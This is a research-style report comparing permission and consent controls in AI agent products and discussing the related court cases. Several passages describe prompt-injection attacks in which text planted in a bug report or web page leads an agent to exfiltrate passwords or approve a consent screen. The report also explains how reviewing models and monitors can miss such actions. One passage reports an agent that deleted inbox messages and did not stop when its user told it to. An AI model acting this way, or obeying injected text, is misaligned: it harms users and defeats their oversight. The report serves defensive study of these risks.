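Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general work with files, apps and websites. According to Anthropic's undated *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers since October 6, 2026, even when the user starts them on a desktop computer.

Each session has a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home or company network. Claude can open local files only through the Claude Desktop app, which checks each request against the user's permissions and opens files only in folders the user has connected. This protects the SSH key better than Codex's default does if the developer connects only the project folder. However, any local file Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

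A single folder grant in Cowork lets Claude read, change and permanently delete the files, although by default it asks before permanent deletion. Anthropic's page doesn't mention a read-only option, but it recommends using a dedicated working folder and keeping backups. The developer could copy the source code and the bug report into a new folder and leave the passwords out. If the code isn't confidential, this also removes one of the Rule of Two's properties.

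Cowork has three approval modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks its actions.

In the automatic mode, Claude skips its review for connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector labels the tool as destructive. A connector's maker might reasonably leave that label off a tool that sends email, because sending email deletes nothing. Claude could then follow an injected request to email the passwords, with no review and no question to the user.

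Screen control is the largest exception. Anthropic warns that when Claude controls the screen, it acts "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". Claude asks before using each application, but no sandbox separates it from what is on the screen. Through an approved app, it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the prompt about permanent deletion doesn't apply.

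The app approvals don't fully separate the apps from one another either. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link opens even if the developer never approved the browser. Approving a file manager could also make the folder grant almost irrelevant, since Claude could then reach the SSH key in a few clicks. Anthropic advises users to block sensitive apps such as banking and to start with low-stakes tasks.

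### Claude in Chrome and Claude Code

Claude in Chrome is an extension that works in the user's existing browser with the user's logins. It can connect to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that Claude can test a page it has just built and read the browser's error messages and network requests. In Claude Desktop, this connection is off by default and the user has to enable it for each conversation (Anthropic, *Get started with Claude in Chrome*), so permission to edit code doesn't include access to the logged-in browser.

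Anthropic lists 15 Chrome permissions that the Claude extension needs. They include the debugger, which lets Claude click and type, and the ability to exchange messages with other programs on the computer. None covers browsing history or bookmarks, so Chrome should block the extension from reading the user's history. With OpenAI's extension, only OpenAI's software could block that access.

The modes are the same as in Cowork, and the newer side panel starts in automatic mode. In an older version, Claude begins with a plan listing the websites it will use and what it will do there. Once the user approves the plan, Claude must ask before using any other site. This is much closer to granting access for one task. In the newer panel's manual mode, the user can approve each action or allow everything on the website, but there is no plan to approve.

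Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also sets limits on particular actions. The table gives the main ones.

| Action | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Downloading a file or entering sensitive information | Claude asks, even on a site the user has set to "always allow" |
| Granting an authorization or changing permission settings | Claude asks in every mode |
| Creating an account or permanently deleting messages | Prohibited |
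| Making a purchase | Prohibited, although another Anthropic page says Claude asks |
| Completing instructions from emails or web content | Prohibited |

The rule on authorizations covers the attack in Hossen's consent experiment, but that experiment used a different harness, so it doesn't measure how well the rule works in Anthropic's extension.

It is less clear what enforces these rules. The guide says that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in "Skip all approvals", but also that Claude asks before granting an authorization in any mode. If both statements are correct, the model itself may have to ensure that it asks. The ban on following instructions from web content almost certainly depends on the model, because ordinary software can't reliably tell when text on a page led to an action.

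Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that Claude asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data, which conflicts with the other page's ban on purchases. Neither page has a date to show which is current, so a user can't rely on the ban to stop Claude from buying something.

Anthropic has a better separation for passwords. With 1Password's extension for Claude, in beta on macOS, the user approves each login with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password without exposing it to Claude. The browser stays signed in afterwards, so Claude can use the account even though it can't reveal the password.

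To set up Claude carefully, the developer would connect a folder without the passwords, leave screen control off, and set the mail connector to ask before sending. The injection in the bug report could still change the summary, but the agent would have no SSH key or password file to send. If the developer also enables Chrome for that conversation, the agent can reach Gmail and the bank. In automatic mode, a separate model checks consequential actions, such as sending a message, against what the developer asked for. An email to a stranger should fail this check, but the model can make mistakes.

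### Agent Origin Sets in Google Chrome

Google makes both the agent and the browser, so it can place limits in Chrome itself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, dated December 8, 2025, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps two lists of origins:

- **Read-only origins** are sites whose content the agent may see.
- **Read-writable origins** are sites where it may also click and type.

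Chrome sends web content to the model only from origins on the lists. If a shopping page contains an advertisement from an unlisted origin, the user sees the advertisement but the agent doesn't. Data from the readable sites can go only to the writable ones.

The gating function decides which origins belong on the lists. The planning model, which reads web pages and chooses the next action, can propose a new origin but can't add it. For a new site, a variant of a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. The browser therefore enforces lists whose contents depend on a model's judgment.

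The critic also reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the planner has to try another. Google based this design partly on CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's planner, however, Chrome's processes the content the agent reads, so the critic has to catch any bad decisions that result.

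A good gating function would have stopped the Comet theft by allowing Reddit and blocking Gmail and the Perplexity account page. The design helps less when a task needs both a site like Reddit and an email account. If the developer asks the agent to summarize a bug on GitHub and email Ana, both GitHub and Gmail are relevant. The critic could still reject a message to a stranger if the description it receives includes the recipient, but Parker doesn't specify whether it does.

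Chrome also allows the model to write only web addresses that are known and public. This would stop an agent from adding a password to the end of an address. It might not stop Ayush Paul's trick of spelling out a name by following links, if the attacker's pages for each letter were all public and known.

Parker wrote that Google first implemented a simpler form of the design that tracked only the read-writable set. It isn't clear whether Chrome hid all other sites from the agent or let the agent read them. If it let the agent read them, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could collect private data from any site, though it could act only on those in the read-writable set.

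Google launched its auto browse agent on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests that winter found that Chrome with Gemini could read a frame from a different origin. This is consistent with a release that had no separate list of origins the agent could read, but the gating function could also have classified the frame as relevant.

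*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August 4 account, says that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task. It mentions the critic but no separate read-only list. Google has therefore confirmed the general limit, but there is no public confirmation that the read-only list has shipped. That protection remains unproven for anyone relying on Chrome to let an agent read a site without acting there.

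Some other checks use fixed rules. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a password stored in Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to those passwords. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words, and ask the user to approve or complete the step. It may not always pause, because Chrome uses models as well as fixed rules to detect these steps.

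### Defaults and enforcement compared

The table gives the usual starting point for each kind of access. Settings chosen by an administrator can change it.

| Product | Data source and action | Default | Who is asked for more | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Change files in a version-controlled workspace | Allowed | Nobody | Operating system |
| Codex | Read files elsewhere on the disk | Apparently allowed | Nobody | Operating system, if a profile denies it |
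| Codex | Change files elsewhere | Blocked | User, or a reviewing model | Operating system |
| Codex | Use the network from a command | Blocked | User, or a reviewing model | Operating system |
| Codex in Chrome | Read or act on a new website | Ask for each host | User | Application |
| Codex in Chrome | Read browsing history | Ask every time | User | Application |
| Codex connectors | Delete or overwrite data | Ask if the tool has a destructive label | User, or a reviewing model | Application and the service's scopes |
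| Claude Cowork | Read or change local files | Connected folders only | User | Application |
| Claude Cowork | Delete local files permanently | Ask | User | Application, except under screen control |
| Claude Cowork | Control the screen | Ask for each app | User | Application, with no sandbox inside the app |
| Claude in Chrome | Act on an ordinary website | Automatic review | A model, then sometimes the user | Model |
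| Chrome auto browse | Open a new site | Allowed if relevant | A model that sees no page content | Browser |
| Chrome auto browse | Open a bank or medical site | Ask | User | Browser, from a fixed list |
| Chrome auto browse | Buy something or send a message | Ask | User | Fixed rules and models |

The operating system enforces Codex's limits on commands, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an equally strong limit for websites where the user is signed in. The application can block a host, and stopping a harmful action on a site usually depends on a model detecting it. Only the website could enforce a rule against sending messages or making payments regardless of what the agent's software did. The measurements of Codex's authority and the flaws in its built-in browser, both described earlier, also show that limiting one route can leave others open.

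### Where the separation is mostly nominal

Some products group permissions in ways that remove the separation. In Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, a high-level grant such as writing files automatically authorizes all related sub-tools, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. The agent also runs common commands such as `ls` and `grep` without asking, because it already has read access. This spares the developer repetitive questions. It is reasonable if the sub-tools do the same kind of thing to the same files, but the developer has to trust Google's grouping instead of approving each sub-tool.

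A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. Cowork's network permissions limit where Claude's code can connect, but they don't apply to web search, web fetching or MCP tools, including Claude in Chrome. A company that allows connections only to its own servers may not realize that Claude can still use an employee's signed-in browser. It would have to turn off web search and Claude in Chrome separately.

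Ego-Lite, a Citro Labs browser that people and agents share, has the same problem with logins. The company's own description, citrolabs' *ego-browser*, says that agents work in an "isolated space" while reusing the user's login state. The isolation lets an agent open pages without taking over the tabs the user is working in, but the agent could still open the user's mail or bank account as the user.

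Reports that Ego-Lite's workspaces share logins are therefore correct for the user's existing sessions. It is unclear from the description whether a new login in one agent's space also appears in another's. If it does, a developer who signed in to a bank for one task would also sign in every other agent, including one reading strangers' bug reports. Separate browser profiles avoid this because each keeps its own cookies. OpenAI's built-in browser and its cloud browser both work this way, and Notebookcheck reports that the cloud browser doesn't touch the user's existing sessions. However, the cloud browser's own sessions can stay active on the remote machine after the user closes the laptop.

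## Who grants the permission, and what users understand by it

Most current products ask the user to decide the difficult cases by pressing a button in a prompt. A press is not reliable evidence of consent, because people sometimes press buttons out of habit and an agent that controls a browser can press them itself.

### What makes a grant valid

Permission is valid only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. Surapani and colleagues describe authority over an agent as layered, with the user in one layer and the organization that deploys the agent in the next. A user may ask for something the organization forbids, or may have no right to use some of the tools it provides. For example, a developer can let an agent read their own notes, but can let it read customer records in the company's database only if the employer has left that choice to the developer.

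The person granting permission also has to know which data source and which actions it covers. Before allowing access to Gmail, for example, a developer should realize that this may let the agent send mail to anyone in their name, but they don't need to understand cookies or OAuth.

Users have to be able to refuse an action while there is still time to prevent it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Nothing outside the model enforced her instructions.

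How strictly to apply these conditions depends on the possible harm. Sending mail from a work account needs much more consent than reading public documentation, which needs very little.

### "Always allow", trusted folders and consent screens

Suppose the agent drafts an email to Ana, and the developer reads it and chooses "always allow". The developer has seen the recipient and text of that email, but not of the later ones they have just approved. A stranger could determine both by putting instructions in a bug report that the agent reads. Standing permission to read the project's source code is easier to defend, because the developer can foresee roughly what it allows. A reasonable test for any standing permission is whether the user could describe the worst action it allows and would still agree to it.

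*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who keeps approving the same thing may simply be tired. The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents, followed by a survey of 115.

Microsoft pointed to its folder-trust prompt when it declined the report about VS Code's browser, but trusting a folder specifies a data source without specifying any action. The developer also can't vouch for everything in the folder, because a stranger wrote the bug report in it. In the survey, 81.3% of practitioners were more willing to grant access with clear bounds, and several interviewees wanted agents to stay within a particular folder. They seem to see the folder as a limit on where the agent may go, which is much less than trusting everything in it.

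An agent that answers a consent screen itself, as in Hossen's experiment, fails the first condition. The account holder may not even know that the screen appeared. The agent's click can still be legitimate if the user has already named the application, the account and the access to grant, because the click then only carries out the user's decision. Wei and Xiong distinguish information that helps someone make a decision from the decision itself. A document containing the instruction "also copy Bob" may be useful to an agent, but its author has no authority to decide who receives the developer's mail.

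### How people answer permission prompts

Android once listed an app's permissions before installation, an early example of how little a prompt can achieve. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

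Coding agents ask for permission much more often. Salerno and colleagues also cite the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier and attribute it to Claude Code users. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. The study Willison described is stronger evidence of it, because few developers in that study refused a clearly dangerous command.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners described their own habits. They could choose more than one answer.

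| Practitioners' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

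The last row supports separating file access from account access. Many people who use agents at work would not let them access email at all, so permission to work on code is weak evidence of what else they would allow.

Survey respondents may have overstated how well they understood their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

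Even an attentive user can have too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' work on files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not what the command would do to the files. These counts don't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, because they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

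Some users replace approval with supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This can work well for code under version control, but it works poorly for email, because the message may already have been sent when the user interrupts.

### Yan's experiment with standing rules

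One remedy is to let people set rules once, before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a reviewing model passed to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

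| Result | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

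Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake. Nearly everyone asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the suggestion. This is a less convincing explanation for private messages, which the assistant read for 35% of the people who approved every action and for 54% of those with their own rules. If similar people answer so differently depending on the design around the prompt, a click is fairly weak evidence of what they want.

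Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why the third group approved more. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to that group, and its difference from the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No participant risked real money or mail.

### Whether finer permissions mean more prompts

A common objection to dividing permissions finely is that each division adds a question, and people read each question less carefully as the number grows. Ten questions that a developer doesn't read could protect them less than one they read carefully. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

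Yan's results don't support the simplest version of this objection, since the group with the most prompts also blocked the most unrequested actions. But participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average, and a developer who has answered prompts for months may behave differently.

More detailed access rules need not produce more prompts. A sandbox can allow access to the project folder and deny access to the SSH key without asking the user about either. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure comes from the product's maker and doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

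The objection is strongest for actions that no rule can settle in advance, such as sending a particular email. Designers can at least save the user's attention for these actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that make an action's consequences clear, including whether the user can reverse it. They also suggest giving users separate ways to reject a single action and a whole approach. Otherwise, a developer who refuses one command for uploading a file may soon have to refuse another that does the same thing.

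### Permission from the user's own gesture

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed treating an action the user takes anyway as permission. In this design, an app that needs the camera includes a camera button that belongs to the operating system. When the user presses it, the system gives the app access to the camera. The app cannot fake the press, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate question.

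On the developer's laptop, the same idea could work through a file picker controlled by the operating system. If the developer picks `bug.txt`, the agent receives that file but not the passwords stored beside it. Similarly, if only the developer can press Send on a finished draft, each press authorizes one message. Both controls satisfy the conditions for consent unusually well because the right person chooses the object and the action at the moment of use.

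Roesner and colleagues designed their prototype for apps that people operate by hand. People use agents largely to avoid making every gesture themselves, and a developer may not know which files a bug involves until the agent has looked. An agent with control of the screen could also press the button itself. To ensure that a person pressed it, the operating system would have to accept only presses from a physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen.

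### Policies that a model writes from the task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which, like Progent, has a model write a policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and other trusted context, and writes conditions on the agent's actions that people can check and ordinary software enforces. The stranger can't influence the policy through the bug report as long as the report stays out of the trusted context. Tsai and Bagdasarian presented the work as a first step, so its evidence is preliminary.

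PAuth authorizes only the operations that a task implies. It also attaches a record of origin to each value, which the service can check. If the developer asks to send Ana a summary, the mail service can check that the address comes from that request.

With both systems, the user consents to a task, and a model works out which actions that consent covers. The user may not realize how much those permissions depend on the agent's plan. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that could write a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. A policy that fits the second plan exactly still allows the agent to disclose data that the first plan would have kept private. Conseca's policies are open to inspection, but a user who skims one-line prompts is unlikely to study a policy for every task.

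Models can also misjudge what a rule covers. Yan separately tested software in which a model sorted tools into categories by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete" could apply to every tool that deletes. When a rule should have blocked a category, the software missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. These tests didn't include deliberately misleading tool descriptions.

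### A model or an administrator as approver

A reviewing model isn't subject to prompt fatigue. In Yan's study, it referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that checkers for coding agents did much worse, approving most out-of-scope actions when the request didn't state its limits. A model can compare an action with the user's instructions, but not with a decision the user never made.

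In a survey cited by Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and letting a model decide, with limited visibility and control.

An administrator can set some rules for a whole company, such as forbidding mail connectors in coding agents so that no employee can approve one by habit. About half of the practitioners in the survey said they or their teams set limits before an agent starts, but the study didn't measure how well those limits worked. An administrator doesn't know what each task needs, so strict rules will sometimes block useful work. The employer's authority also doesn't extend to an employee's private mailbox. People who use a personal agent at home usually have no administrator, so the maker's default settings matter even more.

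| Approach | Who decides | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's gesture | User, at the moment of use | A 2012 prototype for ordinary apps | Agents work without gestures and may be able to imitate them |
| Conseca | Model, before the task | An early prototype | The user may not read or understand the policy |
| PAuth | Software that interprets the request | Perfect scores on benchmark tasks | Real requests are less clear |
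| Reviewing model | Model, for each action | Passed all 7 unrequested actions to users in Yan's study, but approved most out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests | It has to guess at limits the user didn't state |
| Administrator's rules | Employer, in advance | No measured results in these studies | The administrator doesn't know the task |

A combination seems best for the developer. Fixed rules can keep the agent away from the SSH key and the bank, a model can screen routine commands, and the developer can personally send any email to a new recipient.

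### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even a well-informed user's permission may not be enough, because a website runs on someone else's computers. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The suit was over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which could shop on Amazon while signed in as a customer. Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't allow this. Amazon could have blocked the agent if the browser had announced when the agent was active, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

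On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the agent's access to its site, whether or not its customers had. The order would have barred the agent from the site (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026), but the courts put it on hold during the appeal.

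A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the injunction on August 4 (Smith, 2026, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the panel read "accesses" to mean gaining entry. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The panel concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. It also noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

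The panel decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, and it sent the case back to the district court. Because that was enough to overturn the injunction, the panel did not decide whether a customer's permission can substitute for Amazon's. It also left open whether Perplexity might be accessing the computers itself if it had more control over the agent, and whether other laws could make it liable. The ruling therefore does not establish a general right to send an agent wherever one has an account.

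In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for causing more messages to go out after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had agreed to let the company share a promotion with their Facebook friends. The court assumed, without discussing the point, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. If Amazon could prove on different facts that Perplexity accessed its computers, the consent of Amazon's customers might not be enough to authorize that access.

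Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The panel had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20 and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon also objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use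 credentials from secure storage without seeing them.

Amazon reasonably argues that customers can't pass on more access than they have. But if its claim rests on terms that customers accepted without reading, their consent was no better informed than a hurried click on a permission prompt. On security, the panel found Amazon's evidence of risk to its own site limited, although the earlier Comet attack shows that a hijacked agent can misuse a signed-in account.

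A website that can recognize an agent could require the account holder to confirm a payment in person, or use a check like Hossen's gate. It could also block the agent, which gives companies like Perplexity a reason not to identify their agents.
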